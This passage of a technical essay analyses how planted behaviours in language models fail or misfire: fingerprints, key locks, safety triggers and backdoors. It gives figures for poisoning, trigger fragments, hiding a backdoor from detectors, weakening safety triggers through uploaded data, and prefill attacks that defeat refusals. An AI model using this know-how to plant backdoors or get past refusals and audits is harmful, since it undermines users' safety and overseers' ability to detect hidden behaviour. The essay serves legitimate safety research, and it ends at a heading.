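| 4 | Random secret, exact template | 112 | 53 | 47.3% |
| 5 | Semantically similar secret, similar template | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 6 | Semantically similar secret, exact template | 8 | 8 | 100% |

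Going by Li and Kim's examples, a "random secret" is an ordinary instruction placed where the secret would be, such as a long question about how age and background shape people's taste in hip-hop and jazz. A "semantically similar secret" is a new string from the same algorithm that generated the real ones. Since these strings are meaningless, it resembles the real secrets only in appearance.

The words "similar" and "exact" also seem to be swapped. The example for Level 3 wraps the music question in the exact wording of the real template. The example for Level 4, which should have the exact template, asks for an illustration of good customer service and adds only a note that "this message is generated from a fingerprint". Levels 5 and 6 are reversed in the same way. Either the descriptions or the examples must be wrong, but the main result holds either way, because Levels 3 and 4 differ by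 only four replies out of 112 and Levels 5 and 6 don't differ at all.

If the examples are right, a stranger could get the reply without knowing the template. Adding a line about a fingerprint would produce it for 47.3% of ordinary instructions. If each prompt is an independent trial at that rate, five such prompts would have about a 96% chance of producing the reply at least once.

An attacker who discovers a fingerprint can sometimes remove it. Li and Kim assumed that the secret prompts had leaked and trained the model to answer them differently, which reduced the fingerprint success rate to zero. An attacker who had found only the reply and a rough template would have to train on imitations of the prompts instead. It seems plausible that this would also change the model's answers to the real prompts if it responds to both alike.

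The model's trainers wanted it to recognise eight particular strings, but the rates suggest it learned to say "hedgehog" when somebody describes a message as a fingerprint, especially if the message is gibberish. The two words at Level 2, which mention a fingerprint without giving a message, produced the reply in only 1.4% of trials. The rate rose to about half when a message accompanied the mention, and to 100% when that message was gibberish, though the last figure has a wide margin of error because it comes from eight trials.

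### Similar prompts after further training

Xu and colleagues had tried similar prompts too, and their rates were much lower. They trained four fingerprinted models further on three public instruction sets, as a copyist might, and tested the resulting 12 models. The table gives the share of similar prompts that produced the secret reply:

| Fingerprinted model | After Alpaca-GPT4 | After ShareGPT | After Dolly |
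|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.9% | 19.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.9% | 35.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Amber 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The real secret prompts still worked every time on 11 of the 12 models, and 75% of the time on Amber after Alpaca-GPT4. The rates above zero match 1, 22 and 40 replies out of 112. There are also 112 prompts at Li and Kim's Levels 3 and 4, and since Li and Kim built on the original code, the two tests may use the same prompts.

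Further fine-tuning before the test could explain much of the difference. Li and Kim describe none before their six-level test, whereas Xu and colleagues tested models that had been further fine-tuned on many thousands of ordinary answers. Such training may weaken the reply to near-miss prompts faster than the reply to the real secrets. The amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because the ShareGPT and Dolly sets each contain about 15,000 examples, yet the Llama models had very different rates after training on each.

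The rate before further training matters more for the risk of discovery, because a copyist has the published model and can search it for a fingerprint before training it further. The rate after further training is more relevant to someone who has access only to the copyist's finished product.

Another version of the fingerprint was more selective. Training changes only the model's embeddings (the numbers that represent each token on entry) and a small add-on called an adapter, which the owner keeps private. With the adapter attached, an average of 9.2% of similar inputs produced the reply across 11 models, and two fresh sets of secrets never did. Without the adapter, even the real secrets did not produce the reply, so a stranger with only the published model could not trigger the fingerprint. However, the owner needs the suspect model's weights to attach the adapter, and someone who runs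 a copied model as an online service does not share them.

### Does the model respond to the template or the secret?

Li and Kim looked for an explanation in the fingerprinted model's attention heads, components that assign a weight to each earlier token and pass on information in proportion to the weights. They compared a case where the real secret produced the reply with one where a wrong secret did. In both cases, all nine heads they discuss gave a large weight to the first token of the template that follows the secret. Li and Kim suggest that the prompt's format may control the reply more than the secret does.

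This fits the high rates at Levels 3 and 4, but it is weak evidence by itself because Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads and Li and Kim compared the patterns by eye. They did not test whether altering the attention would stop the reply, and they say the idea needs further validation. It would be useful to add a third case, a prompt that contains the template but doesn't produce the reply, as happened with about half of the Level 3 prompts. If the heads focus on the same token there, that focus cannot be what sets off the reply.

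A model that attends to a template token may still be using the secret. The first template token after the secret is the earliest one that can draw on the whole string, so it may carry a summary of it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in Gaperon, a family of models with harmless backdoors planted during pretraining. Three Latin words in sequence make these models switch from English to French or German. In the 8-billion-parameter version, information about the whole trigger gathers at its last token within roughly the first eighth of the network, then spreads through the later layers. An attention head near the end of a network could therefore focus on one token and still receive information about several others.

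In the tests, replacing an ordinary instruction with gibberish raised the rate from about 50% to 100%, so the content of the secret's slot matters. But the model seems unable to tell one piece of gibberish from another.

### Invented triggers and near-trigger accuracy

Lasnier and colleagues needed near-miss prompts for a different purpose, and built them more carefully than most. For each language, they invented ten fake Latin triggers that matched the real one in total number of tokens and in the number of tokens in each word. The matching rules out trivial differences such as length, since a model might ignore a phrase simply because it is shorter. Using ten fakes also averages out the quirks of any one.

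They then ran the model on 1,000 English passages with a real or a fake trigger. They copied the internal activity of one component at a time from the runs with the real trigger into the runs with a fake one, and measured how much more probable the first French or German token became. This locates the components that distinguish the real trigger from fake ones. It doesn't measure a misactivation rate, but a tester could use the same prompts to do so by letting the model continue each passage after a fake trigger and counting how often it changes language.

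Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, did measure misactivation for a backdoor of this kind. Their main finding is that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a model of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, however much clean text accompanies them. In a second set of experiments, they resumed the pretraining of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, on texts that switch from English to German after the words "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". Besides the attack success rate, they reported two other scores. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of texts without the trigger that don't switch language. Near-trigger accuracy (NTA) is the share that don't switch after a similar-looking but different trigger. Both give misactivation rates directly:

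$$\text{MAR}_{\text{ordinary}} = 1 - \text{CA}, \qquad \text{MAR}_{\text{near miss}} = 1 - \text{NTA}$$

Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on up to ten batches of text in which every example was poisoned. Clean accuracy did not change, but near-trigger accuracy was "somewhat degraded", which a tester who tried only ordinary text would have missed. When the researchers mixed clean examples in with the poisoned ones, near-trigger accuracy stayed high. This makes sense because a batch of only triggered text does little to train the model not to switch after the wrong words.

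Souly and colleagues also continued pretraining on clean text after five poisoned batches. Near-trigger accuracy quickly recovered to almost 1, but the response to the real trigger faded slowly, so the backdoor became more precise before it weakened much. They point out that this favours an attacker who poisons the data early, because later training makes the backdoor harder to detect. Further training could explain the low rates that Xu and colleagues found only if it affected fingerprints in the same way.

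Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger followed the request. The backdoor was precise from the start, and near-trigger accuracy stayed high throughout. For every harmful question with the trigger that was answered, their data included a harmful question without the trigger that was refused. This trained the model directly to refuse when the trigger was missing.

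### Fragments of a trigger sentence

Random strings and invented Latin seldom occur by accident, but an ordinary sentence does, at least in part. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, showed how much this matters for BERT, an earlier language model that they used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their trigger was "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". A review that contains this sentence should receive the label the attacker wants. They added the sentence or a fragment of it to reviews whose correct label was the other one:

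| Text added to the review | Attacker's label, backdoored model | Attacker's label, clean model |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trigger sentence | 95.97% | 6.21% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 94.41% | 6.90% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 92.65% | 6.70% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 39.59% | 5.77% |

Two of the fragments worked almost as well as the real trigger, and anybody might write them in a film review. The fragments have little effect without the poisoning, since the clean model mislabels only about 6 or 7% of reviews whichever text is added.

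Yang and colleagues named this measure the false triggered rate. For a fragment of a trigger, it is the share of inputs from other categories that the model assigns to the attacker's category when the fragment is added. For a whole trigger, it is the average over its fragments. They inserted each fragment into every eligible review because a test set may contain very few reviews where it occurs naturally. Across five datasets for sentiment and toxic language, the average rate for sentence triggers ranged from 55% to 99%.

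Later work has used the same name for an easier test. *MEGen* measured its false triggered rate, which never exceeded 1.4%, on clean inputs with no fragment of the trigger added, whereas Yang and colleagues tested near misses. The two papers therefore don't show that backdoors became fifty times more precise between 2021 and 2024.

### Near misses in the training data

A developer can also add near misses to the training data to teach the model not to respond to them. Yang and colleagues replaced their trigger sentence with a set of three words that all had to be present, such as "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". They then added correctly labelled training examples that contained only two of the three, and limited training to the embeddings of the trigger words. The average false triggered rate fell to between 4% and 10%, while the full set of words still worked in more than 95% of cases.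 On film reviews the rate was 8.35%. A clean model gets 6 or 7% wrong with comparable fragments, so most of the remaining false triggers may have been ordinary classification errors.

Their attention maps include the comparison missing from Li and Kim's. When all three words are present, the attention that feeds into the final label concentrates on one of them, "friends", but when one word is missing, the pattern looks like a clean model's.

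Training on near misses can also work when the trigger depends on a prompt's meaning. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, planted four backdoors in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. One responds with a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but should stay inactive when a user merely mentions the books. Ordinary instructions made up 90% of the training data. About half of the remaining prompts met the condition, and the others were near misses. Early in training, the backdoor misfired on a significant fraction of the prompts outside its condition. By the end, it activated on every prompt that met the condition, and its misactivation rate rounded to zero.

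Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the backdoor from their own detection method by penalising the model when its internal activity on near misses differed from a clean model's. Even the mildest penalty they tried raised both error rates. The backdoor responded to only 43% of the prompts that should have set it off and to 6% of those that should not have.

Li and Kim also trained on near misses, but their model still answered "hedgehog" to all 16 new strings at Levels 5 and 6. The share of near misses was about the same in both studies, 6% for Li and Kim and 5% for Haselhorst and colleagues, so a likelier explanation is that there is no general rule for recognising the fingerprint. A model can learn how mentioning Harry Potter differs from being obsessed with Harry Potter and apply that to new sentences, but the eight meaningless strings differ from their eight imitations only in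 which ones the trainers chose. A model can fit both sets by memorising the imitations as exceptions, and it would then treat any new string as a fingerprint.

### Conditions that nobody planned

In every test so far, somebody had chosen the trigger and could say which prompts lay outside it. When a model picks up a behaviour by accident, nobody has chosen a trigger, so researchers can only judge how closely a prompt resembles the training prompts. The conditional misalignment study of 2026 examined such behaviours and found that prompts which merely resemble the training prompts can bring out misaligned answers.

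When a trigger has no set definition, the misactivation rate depends on how the tester defines it. Suppose a model gives harmful advice whenever a question resembles its training data. If the tester defines the trigger as an exact match with a training prompt, each of these answers is a misactivation. If the trigger is a general resemblance to the training data, the same answers are correct activations and the rate may be close to zero, although the person asking receives the same advice. In these cases, reporting how often the behaviour appears at each degree of resemblance, as Li and Kim did for the fingerprint, is more useful than dividing the prompts into two groups.

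An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can look for prompts that produce unusual internal activity, whatever the model writes. Haselhorst and colleagues do this by training a clean model to copy a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looking for prompts where the two still differ. They used 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the difference on prompts that merely concern the books was about six standard deviations above the group average, although the finished backdoor rarely if ever misfires. A model can therefore process near misses differently from other prompts even when its misactivation rate is zero, and an auditor can use that difference to work out the trigger.

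Haselhorst and colleagues applied the same method to released models that might censor political topics. In Qwen2.5 7B, the signal for prompts on subjects politically sensitive in China was five standard deviations above that for ordinary prompts, while near-miss prompts did not stand out. The signal in a DeepSeek model was much weaker, at less than one standard deviation. They caution that such a comparison cannot show whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose.

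## Why does the behaviour fail to appear on ordinary prompts?

Soon after training, planted behaviours usually appear when they should. In direct tests, Li and Kim's fingerprinted model gave its secret reply to all eight secret prompts, and their medical lock let through only 0.27% of unauthorised questions. The bypass rate can be much higher if the prompt contains an altered trigger, if somebody trains the model further, or if the training data also contain a trigger for the opposite behaviour.

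### Guessing the key

An outsider could get past a lock by guessing the key or by finding another string that the model treats the same way. Liu and colleagues tested this with random strings of 5, 10 or 20 tokens, ten of each length, drawn by the same method as the real key, and none of them opened a lock.

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token keys, so a random string would almost certainly not match the real one. The more useful result is that the models didn't accept just any gibberish in place of the key, since Li and Kim's fingerprinted model treated every new random string like one of its real secrets. But 30 strings are too few to be conclusive. If one random string in 20 worked as a key, a test of 30 would miss this about a fifth of the time.

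Liu and colleagues tested the lock with random strings, which have almost nothing in common with the real key, so the test can't establish their conclusion that the lock requires an exact match. They would need to try near matches, such as the real key with one token replaced. Someone who had seen part of the key, or half remembered it, would make guesses like these.

Near copies of a password have also triggered behaviour that was tied to the password itself. The method in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) trains a model on examples of an unwanted behaviour, under a prompt that asks for the behaviour only when a rare password is present. An operator can block the password once the model is in service. The model should behave well whenever the password is missing, so bad behaviour without it is a bypass. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method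 to reckless advice about extreme sports and found that variants of the password brought the advice back.

The method includes training against wrong passwords. In one of its original experiments, 3,743 examples contained the right password, 282 had a wrong one and 94 had none. But the researchers chose the wrong passwords because they were rare, not because they resembled the right one, so the model probably got little training in telling the right password from near copies. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise trained against lines such as "Password: 1234", which looks nothing like their real password, a sentence.

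Africa and Holmes instead use a new token that no user can type, and remove it before the model is deployed. With the token removed, the most effective of 21 typed prompts raised the danger score on sports and finance questions to at most 0.02 above the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The wrong-key test also leaves out prompts with no key. For Liu and colleagues' locked Llama 2 7B, the recovery formula gives a bypass rate of about 17% on questions about the fictitious authors, so an outsider could get some answers without a key. A lock also depends on the model identifying which questions are restricted. Li and Kim report that their models sometimes confused public and restricted questions, especially borderline or paraphrased ones. Somebody who rewords a medical question may therefore get an answer without the key.

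### Changing the trigger's wording or position

People who know the trigger may alter it by accident, for instance by typing it in lower case or putting it in the wrong place. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) measured the effect of such changes on a small model that controls a robot arm using camera images, the arm's position and a written instruction. The planted behaviour, a movement that makes the task fail, should appear when the position data contain a certain signature and the instruction ends with a certain word in square brackets. The researchers kept the signature and tested variations of the text on 100 moments from recorded tasks.

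| Text in the instruction | Behaviour appeared |
|---|---|
| Exact trigger at the end | 67% |
| Trigger in lower case | 69% |
| Trigger with extra spaces inside the brackets | 69% |
| Exact trigger in mid-sentence | 52% |
| Exact trigger at the start | 20% |
| Other bracketed words, never used in training | 10–48% |
| Paraphrases of the trigger | 0% |
| No trigger text | 0% |

Case and spacing made no real difference, since two percentage points here are just two of the 100 moments. However, moving the exact trigger from the end of the instruction to the start raised the bypass rate from 33% to 80%. The training examples always had the trigger at the end, so the model seems to have learned the position as part of the trigger. Similarly, a model failed to recognise Liu and colleagues' key when they put it in the user's message.

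As with unplanned behaviours, the error rates depend on how strictly the tester defines the trigger. For example, if anything with the same meaning counts as the trigger, the paraphrases have a bypass rate of 100%. Syeda and Elmahallawy describe the trigger as a key that tolerates changes of format, which fits the results better than the idea that the model responds to the word's meaning. The results for other bracketed words suggest that the brackets help trigger the behaviour.

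The choice of password may matter less than where it is placed. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several passwords and found only very minor differences in their models' performance, both when the models were locked and after attempts to recover the hidden ability.

### Failures with the exact trigger

The robot's trigger failed a third of the time even when the researchers reproduced it exactly, partly because of the scoring rule. Syeda and Elmahallawy counted a movement as the planted one if it was within 1.5 standard deviations of the target. The bypass rate for the exact trigger would be 56% with a limit of 1 and 17% with a limit of 2. Text behaviours with a fixed reply avoid this problem, because the reply either matches or doesn't.

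Some behaviours are also harder to produce than others. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to respond to one trigger in different ways. The trigger worked every time when the response was a fixed phrase, a scam message, bad security advice or insecure code. When the model was supposed to promote a chosen brand in conversations about technology, it did so in only 44% of the cases where it should have. Promotion has no fixed wording and has to suit each conversation, which may make it harder to learn and to score. A bypass rate measured on a fixed phrase is therefore a poor guide to how the same trigger would perform with a more open-ended behaviour.

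The choice of training examples has a large effect on how reliably the safety trigger works. Wang and colleagues tested the attacked model on harmful questions, with the secret text present every time. The model failed to refuse 3.64% of the questions when the 11 safe examples were taken one from each category of harm, 7.64% when they were picked at random, and 20.73% when a language model generated them. Examples from every category probably help the model apply the refusal to more kinds of request.

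The same defence also worked less well on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the bypass rate was 14.91%, compared with 75.64% for the attacked model without a defence. Li and Kim found a rate of 6.9% on Llama 3.1 8B.

### How further training opens a lock

The owner of a locked model may want to update it later, to add knowledge or improve its general skills. Li and Kim imitated such an update by training their medical lock further on the Alpaca or Dolly instructions. They published the accuracy, precision and recall of the updated models but not their bypass rates, which have to be derived. Three-quarters of the test questions deserve an answer, so the recovery formula becomes

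$$\text{BPR} = \frac{3\,r\,(1-p)}{p}$$

where *r* is recall and *p* is precision. The two updates then give

$$\text{Alpaca: } \frac{3 \times 0.9035 \times 0.2387}{0.7613} \approx 0.85 \qquad \text{Dolly: } \frac{3 \times 0.9303 \times 0.1119}{0.8881} \approx 0.35$$

For every 1,000 Alpaca test questions, the model should answer 750 and refuse the 250 asked without the key. It answers 90.35% of the 750, or about 678. These make up only 76.13% of all its answers, so it must give about 890 in total. The model therefore also answers about 212 of the 250 questions it should refuse.

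The table gives the derived rates for both of Li and Kim's locks. For the author lock, the calculation assumes that 95% of the test questions should be answered.

| Lock | Further training | Wrongful refusals | Restricted answers without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 9.2% | 0.3% |
| Medical | Alpaca | 9.7% | 85% |
| Medical | Dolly | 7.0% | 35% |
| Author | None | 32.1% | 42% |
| Author | Alpaca | 26.9% | 74% |
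| Author | Dolly | 17.9% | 83% |

The published accuracies support these assumptions. After each update, accuracy, precision and recall together imply that almost exactly 75% of the medical questions and 95% of the author questions should have been answered. The rates for the author lock are still less certain, because its published error rates don't match the derived ones even before the update.

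After the Alpaca update, the medical model refused about 15% of the questions it should have refused and 9.7% of those it should have answered, so the key no longer had much effect on whether the model answered. Its accuracy was 71.52%, lower than the 75% that a model with no lock would have scored by answering every question.

The medical lock probably weakened because the new examples trained the model to answer questions, and none in either collection reinforced its refusal of medical questions without a key. Unfamiliar text can't be the main problem, because the public questions in the lock's original training also came from Alpaca. Neither collection was consistently more harmful, since Alpaca did more damage to the medical lock and Dolly did more to the author lock.

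Here the owner's own maintenance opens the lock, with no attacker involved. The lock was designed on the assumption that outsiders can send prompts but can't change the weights. Li and Kim conclude that the owner would have to train the lock again after each update. That would take substantial resources because their lock uses thousands of paired examples, and an owner who checked only that the updated model still answered well would not notice the need to retrain.

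### Why fingerprints last longer

All eight of Li and Kim's secret prompts still produced the fingerprint reply after further training of the same kind on Alpaca, Dolly or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

They also tried pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero and is commonly used to shrink a model or get rid of a backdoor. They pruned the attention layers and the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, by different amounts. They then trained some models further on Alpaca.

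| Weights removed (attention / feedforward) | Prompts that worked after pruning | After pruning and Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% / 40% | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 40% / 40% | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 40% / 50% | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 50% / 50% | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Li and Kim tested all eight of the owner's prompts. They had the model choose the most probable token at each step, so repeating the test would give the same replies. The bypass rate of 0% is therefore exact for that model, although another training run might behave differently.

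A copyist might be able to defeat an ownership claim without the heaviest pruning. If the owner requires every secret prompt to work, the single failure at 40% pruning with Alpaca training is enough. Li and Kim chose pruning levels meant to preserve general ability but give no benchmark scores for the pruned models, so it is unclear how much of that ability a copyist would lose.

They attribute the contrast with the lock to two features of the behaviour. The first is how much of the model's output it affects. A fingerprint involves one odd reply, while a lock covers all medical answers. The second is how many judgements the model has to make. It only has to recall a memorised pair for a fingerprint, but for a lock it has to decide whether the question is restricted and then whether the key is present. Ordinary training is more likely to disturb a broad behaviour that depends on several judgements.

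This account fits the results, but Li and Kim compared only three mechanisms, which also differ in their training methods and amounts of data. A simpler explanation would also account for the difference. General instruction data contain many ordinary questions with helpful answers, which directly conflict with a lock's refusals, and almost nothing like a request to decrypt a random string. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a lock further on data that include no ordinary questions.

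### The safety trigger after further training

Li and Kim's safety trigger also seems to survive further training. Its bypass rate was 5.45% at first, 8.0% after training on Alpaca and 7.27% after training on Dolly. These percentages match 15, 22 and 20 answers to 275 harmful questions, so the increases are small enough to be due to chance.

However, Li and Kim added the safe examples to the data again during the further training. A company that controls the whole process could realistically do this every time. But it makes the comparison with the lock unfair, because Li and Kim don't describe repeating any examples for the lock. Their result shows that the provider can maintain the behaviour, but not how long it would last if the safe examples weren't added again.

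Wang and colleagues tested a related case in which a customer mixes 100 harmful examples with 1,000 examples of a legitimate task. The table shows the share of harmful questions the model did not refuse.

| Training data and defence | Summarising dialogues | Writing database queries |
|---|---|---|
| Task examples only, no defence | 6.55% | 8.73% |
| Task and harmful examples, no defence | 72.00% | 55.64% |
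| Task and harmful examples, safety trigger | 10.55% | 6.91% |

The first row helps to interpret the last. Training on a harmless task somewhat weakened the original model's refusals, from a starting bypass rate of 3.27%. On database queries, the attacked model with the safety trigger refused more often than an unattacked model. On dialogue summaries it refused less often, but the gap of four percentage points is much smaller than its bypass rate of 10.55% might suggest.

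### A competing trigger in the training data

A customer who uploads training data could try to weaken the safety trigger with a competing trigger, a second hidden text that the uploaded examples link to harmful answers. In Li and Kim's tests, a small number of such examples raised the bypass rate from 5.5% to 18.86% (the paper's main text has 18.76%), and many more raised it to 26.79%. The safety trigger still had a large effect, since the attacked model answered about 95% of harmful questions when it had no defence.

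In Li and Kim's interpretation, when a prompt contains both triggers, the model follows whichever of the two learned associations is stronger. The higher rate in the larger test fits this idea, but the other harmful examples also changed in that test, so it doesn't isolate the effect of quantity.

They don't say whether the test prompts contained the competing trigger as well as the provider's text. If the prompts contained both, only someone who knew the competing trigger could exploit the weakness. If they contained only the provider's text, the uploaded examples had weakened the safety trigger for every user of that model, which would be a more serious failure.

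The bypass rate also depended on the provider's training settings. Li and Kim kept the smaller set of competing examples and tried five combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. The bypass rate ranged from 12.83% to 33.21%. One extra pass, with everything else unchanged, raised it from 18.86% to 33.21%. The model always chose the most probable token in these tests, so random variation in its answers can't explain the spread.

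Li and Kim give the rate without a competing trigger for only one of the five combinations. Some of the others may produce a weaker safety trigger even without an attack, in which case the attack does not explain all of the spread. A provider would need to measure the rate with and without a competing trigger under its own settings to know how much protection such a trigger could remove.

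## How does prefilling the answer change the two rates?

In a prefill test, the tester writes the first words of the answer and the model continues from them, whereas in a direct test it writes the whole answer itself. The supplied words usually agree to the request, because a model that has learned to refuse would seldom begin that way by itself. Li and Kim ran both tests on their locks:

| Lock | Test | Misactivation rate | Bypass rate |
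|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Direct | 9.23% | 0.27% |
| Medical | Prefill | 9.87% | 45.73% |
| Author | Direct | 14.5% | 66.94% |
| Author | Prefill | 11.25% | 85.56% |

For these locks, a bypass means the model gives an answer it should withhold, and a misactivation probably means it refuses a question it should answer. The medical lock almost never failed when Li and Kim only asked a question, but it failed nearly half the time when they also supplied the start of the answer. The author lock failed on two questions in three without prefilling, and more often with it.

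The rows Li and Kim label "Jailbreak" almost certainly show prefill tests, because they call the two settings "direct and prefill" in the caption and give prefilling as their example of a jailbreak in the main text. Some doubt remains because they mention "prompt-based jailbreak attacks" in the appendix, which could also mean cleverly worded questions.

The table is good evidence that prefilling raises the bypass rate, but it shows little about misactivation, because Li and Kim don't say whether they prefilled the public questions too. An opening that agrees to the request should make wrongful refusals rarer, for the same reason that it makes leaks more common. If prefilling had removed wrongful refusals from the medical lock as often as it removed rightful ones, the misactivation rate would have fallen from 9.23% to about 5%, but it rose slightly. Perhaps Li and Kim prefilled only the restricted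 questions, and the two misactivation rates come from two runs of the same test. The author lock's rate did fall, but its two values are consistent with 58 and 45 refusals in 400 questions, a difference small enough to be chance.

### The safety trigger under prefilling

Li and Kim also prefilled the answers of a model that had been through a fine-tuning attack and had the safety trigger as its defence. They used harmful questions from two public collections, HEx-PHI and AdvBench. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer:

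| Questions | No defence, direct | Safety trigger, direct | Safety trigger, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 94.91% | 5.45% | 94.55% |
| AdvBench | 94.04% | 1.35% | 97.12% |

(The paper lists the 94.04% under HEx-PHI, but this seems to be a slip. The figure matches 489 of AdvBench's 520 questions, and no whole number of the 275 from HEx-PHI.)

With the trigger still in the prompt, prefilling raised the number of harmful answers on HEx-PHI from 15 to 260, about as many as the undefended model gave without prefilling (261). Li and Kim also had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The average rose from 1.23 to 4.72, so the replies were harmful in substance rather than empty or confused text that merely lacked a refusal.

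The increase in the bypass rate isn't a fair way to compare the mechanisms, because the author lock had few refusals left to lose. A better measure is the share of the direct test's refusals that disappeared under prefilling:

$$\text{share of refusals lost} = \frac{\text{BPR}_{\text{prefill}} - \text{BPR}_{\text{direct}}}{1 - \text{BPR}_{\text{direct}}}$$

| Behaviour | Refused in the direct test | Share of refusals lost |
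|---|---|---|
| Medical lock | 99.73% | 46% |
| Author lock | 33.06% | 56% |
| Safety trigger, HEx-PHI | 94.55% | 94% |
| Safety trigger, AdvBench | 98.65% | 97% |

By this measure the two locks are fairly similar, and both resist prefilling much better than the safety trigger does.

### How 0.27% and 45.73% can both be right

Because each token depends on the answer so far, the opening affects everything after it. When a medical question arrives without the key, the process goes roughly like this:

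1. The model computes a probability for every possible first token. After the lock's training, nearly all the probability goes to tokens that begin an apology.
2. The model picks one of these tokens. The text now contains the start of an apology, which makes the rest of a refusal very likely.
3. In a prefill test, the tester's words take the place of these first choices. The model then has to continue an answer that has already agreed to help, and the lock's training may have done little to prepare it for that.

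A direct test therefore measures two things at once: how often the model begins to comply, and what it does next. A prefill test measures only what it does next. Let *q* be the probability that the model opens with agreement when left to itself. Let *c* be the probability that it gives the restricted answer after such an opening, and *u* the probability that it does so after any other opening. Then

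$$\text{BPR}_{\text{direct}} = q\,c + (1-q)\,u, \qquad \text{BPR}_{\text{prefill}} = c$$

If the model never gives a restricted answer after a refusing opening (*u* = 0), and *c* is 45.73%, as for the medical lock, then a direct rate of 0.27% requires *q* to be about 0.59%. In 10,000 direct attempts, the model would open with agreement about 59 times and give the restricted answer in about 27 of those. With prefilling, all 10,000 answers would open with agreement, and about 4,573 would go on to the restricted content. The model's weights and its tendency to continue after agreeing are the same in both tests.

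The example treats all questions and all agreeing openings as equal, but they aren't. The tester's opening may be easier or harder to continue than one the model would have chosen.

The measured bypass rate also depends on how the model picks tokens. If it always takes the most probable token, it will never choose an answer's opening with a probability of 49% when a refusal has 51%. A direct test would then show no bypass, although the model was close to answering. Random sampling would reveal this because it would sometimes choose that opening.

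### Refusals that depend on their first few words

Ordinary safety training has the same weakness. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls it shallow safety alignment, because the training changes the model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. In the paper's tests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers to harmful questions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

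They then tested the pretrained version of the same model, which has had no safety training. Its answers were harmful 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when they were prefilled with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model that has only learned to begin with an apology can therefore look almost as safe as one with full safety training. Prefilling can make a model either more or less likely to refuse, so a prefill result is hard to interpret unless you know which opening was used.

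Qi and colleagues also compared the pretrained and chat versions' predictions for each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%, so the first five accounted for most of the effect.

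These figures add a comparison missing from Li and Kim's test of the safety trigger. They come from the same chat model without harmful fine-tuning, also tested on questions from HEx-PHI. This model failed in at most 57% of cases, against 94.55% for the attacked model with the safety trigger. The openings and the scoring differ, so the gap is only suggestive. It would make sense if the trigger restores the refusal at the start of the answer but not the original model's resistance later in the answer.

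Qi and colleagues explain why training has little effect on the later tokens. People who write example answers don't write refusals that begin halfway through harmful instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, it is rarely penalised for what it would say after a harmful opening. In the extreme case, training could reduce the probability of the first harmful token to zero without changing what follows it. The model would then never produce the harmful answer on its own, but would be certain to complete it if someone supplied the first token.

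The loss that trains the lock allows the same shortcut. It depends on *g(B)*, the change in the log-probability of the rejected reply, which for an unauthorised medical question is the detailed answer. The probability of that answer is a product over tokens, so *g(B)* is a sum:

$$g(B) = \sum_{t} \log \frac{p(b_t \mid \text{prompt},\, b_{<t})}{p_0(b_t \mid \text{prompt},\, b_{<t})}$$

Here *b_t* is the token at position *t* of the detailed answer, and *b_{<t}* stands for the tokens before it. Suppose the answer is 100 tokens long and training makes it 1,000 times less probable, which lowers *g(B)* by about 6.9. Training could do this by making the first token 1,000 times less probable and leaving the others unchanged, or by making every token about 7% less probable. The loss is the same in both cases. If a tester then supplies the first token, the rest of the answer is as probable as it was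 before training in the first case, but still about 930 times less probable in the second.

This may be why the locks resist prefilling better than the safety trigger does. The lock's loss includes the detailed answer as a reply to avoid, so training can lower the probability of the answer's later tokens too. The safety trigger is trained on 11 safe replies, and nothing in them discourages the later part of a harmful reply. The attacked model has also trained on 100 harmful examples, which teach it to complete such answers. This explanation is a guess, because Li and Kim did not measure the probabilities token by token, and the two mechanisms also differ greatly in how much training data they use.

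Li and Kim had already proposed a general account of such failures in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (2024; presented at ICLR 2026). They describe refusal as an implicit choice between fulfilling a request and declining it, and say that the choice holds for only a limited number of tokens. On this view, refusal would be more robust if the model made the choice again at each step. Likewise, a lock would have to check again, partway through an answer, whether the question was restricted and whether the key was present.

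### Training a refusal to hold later in the answer

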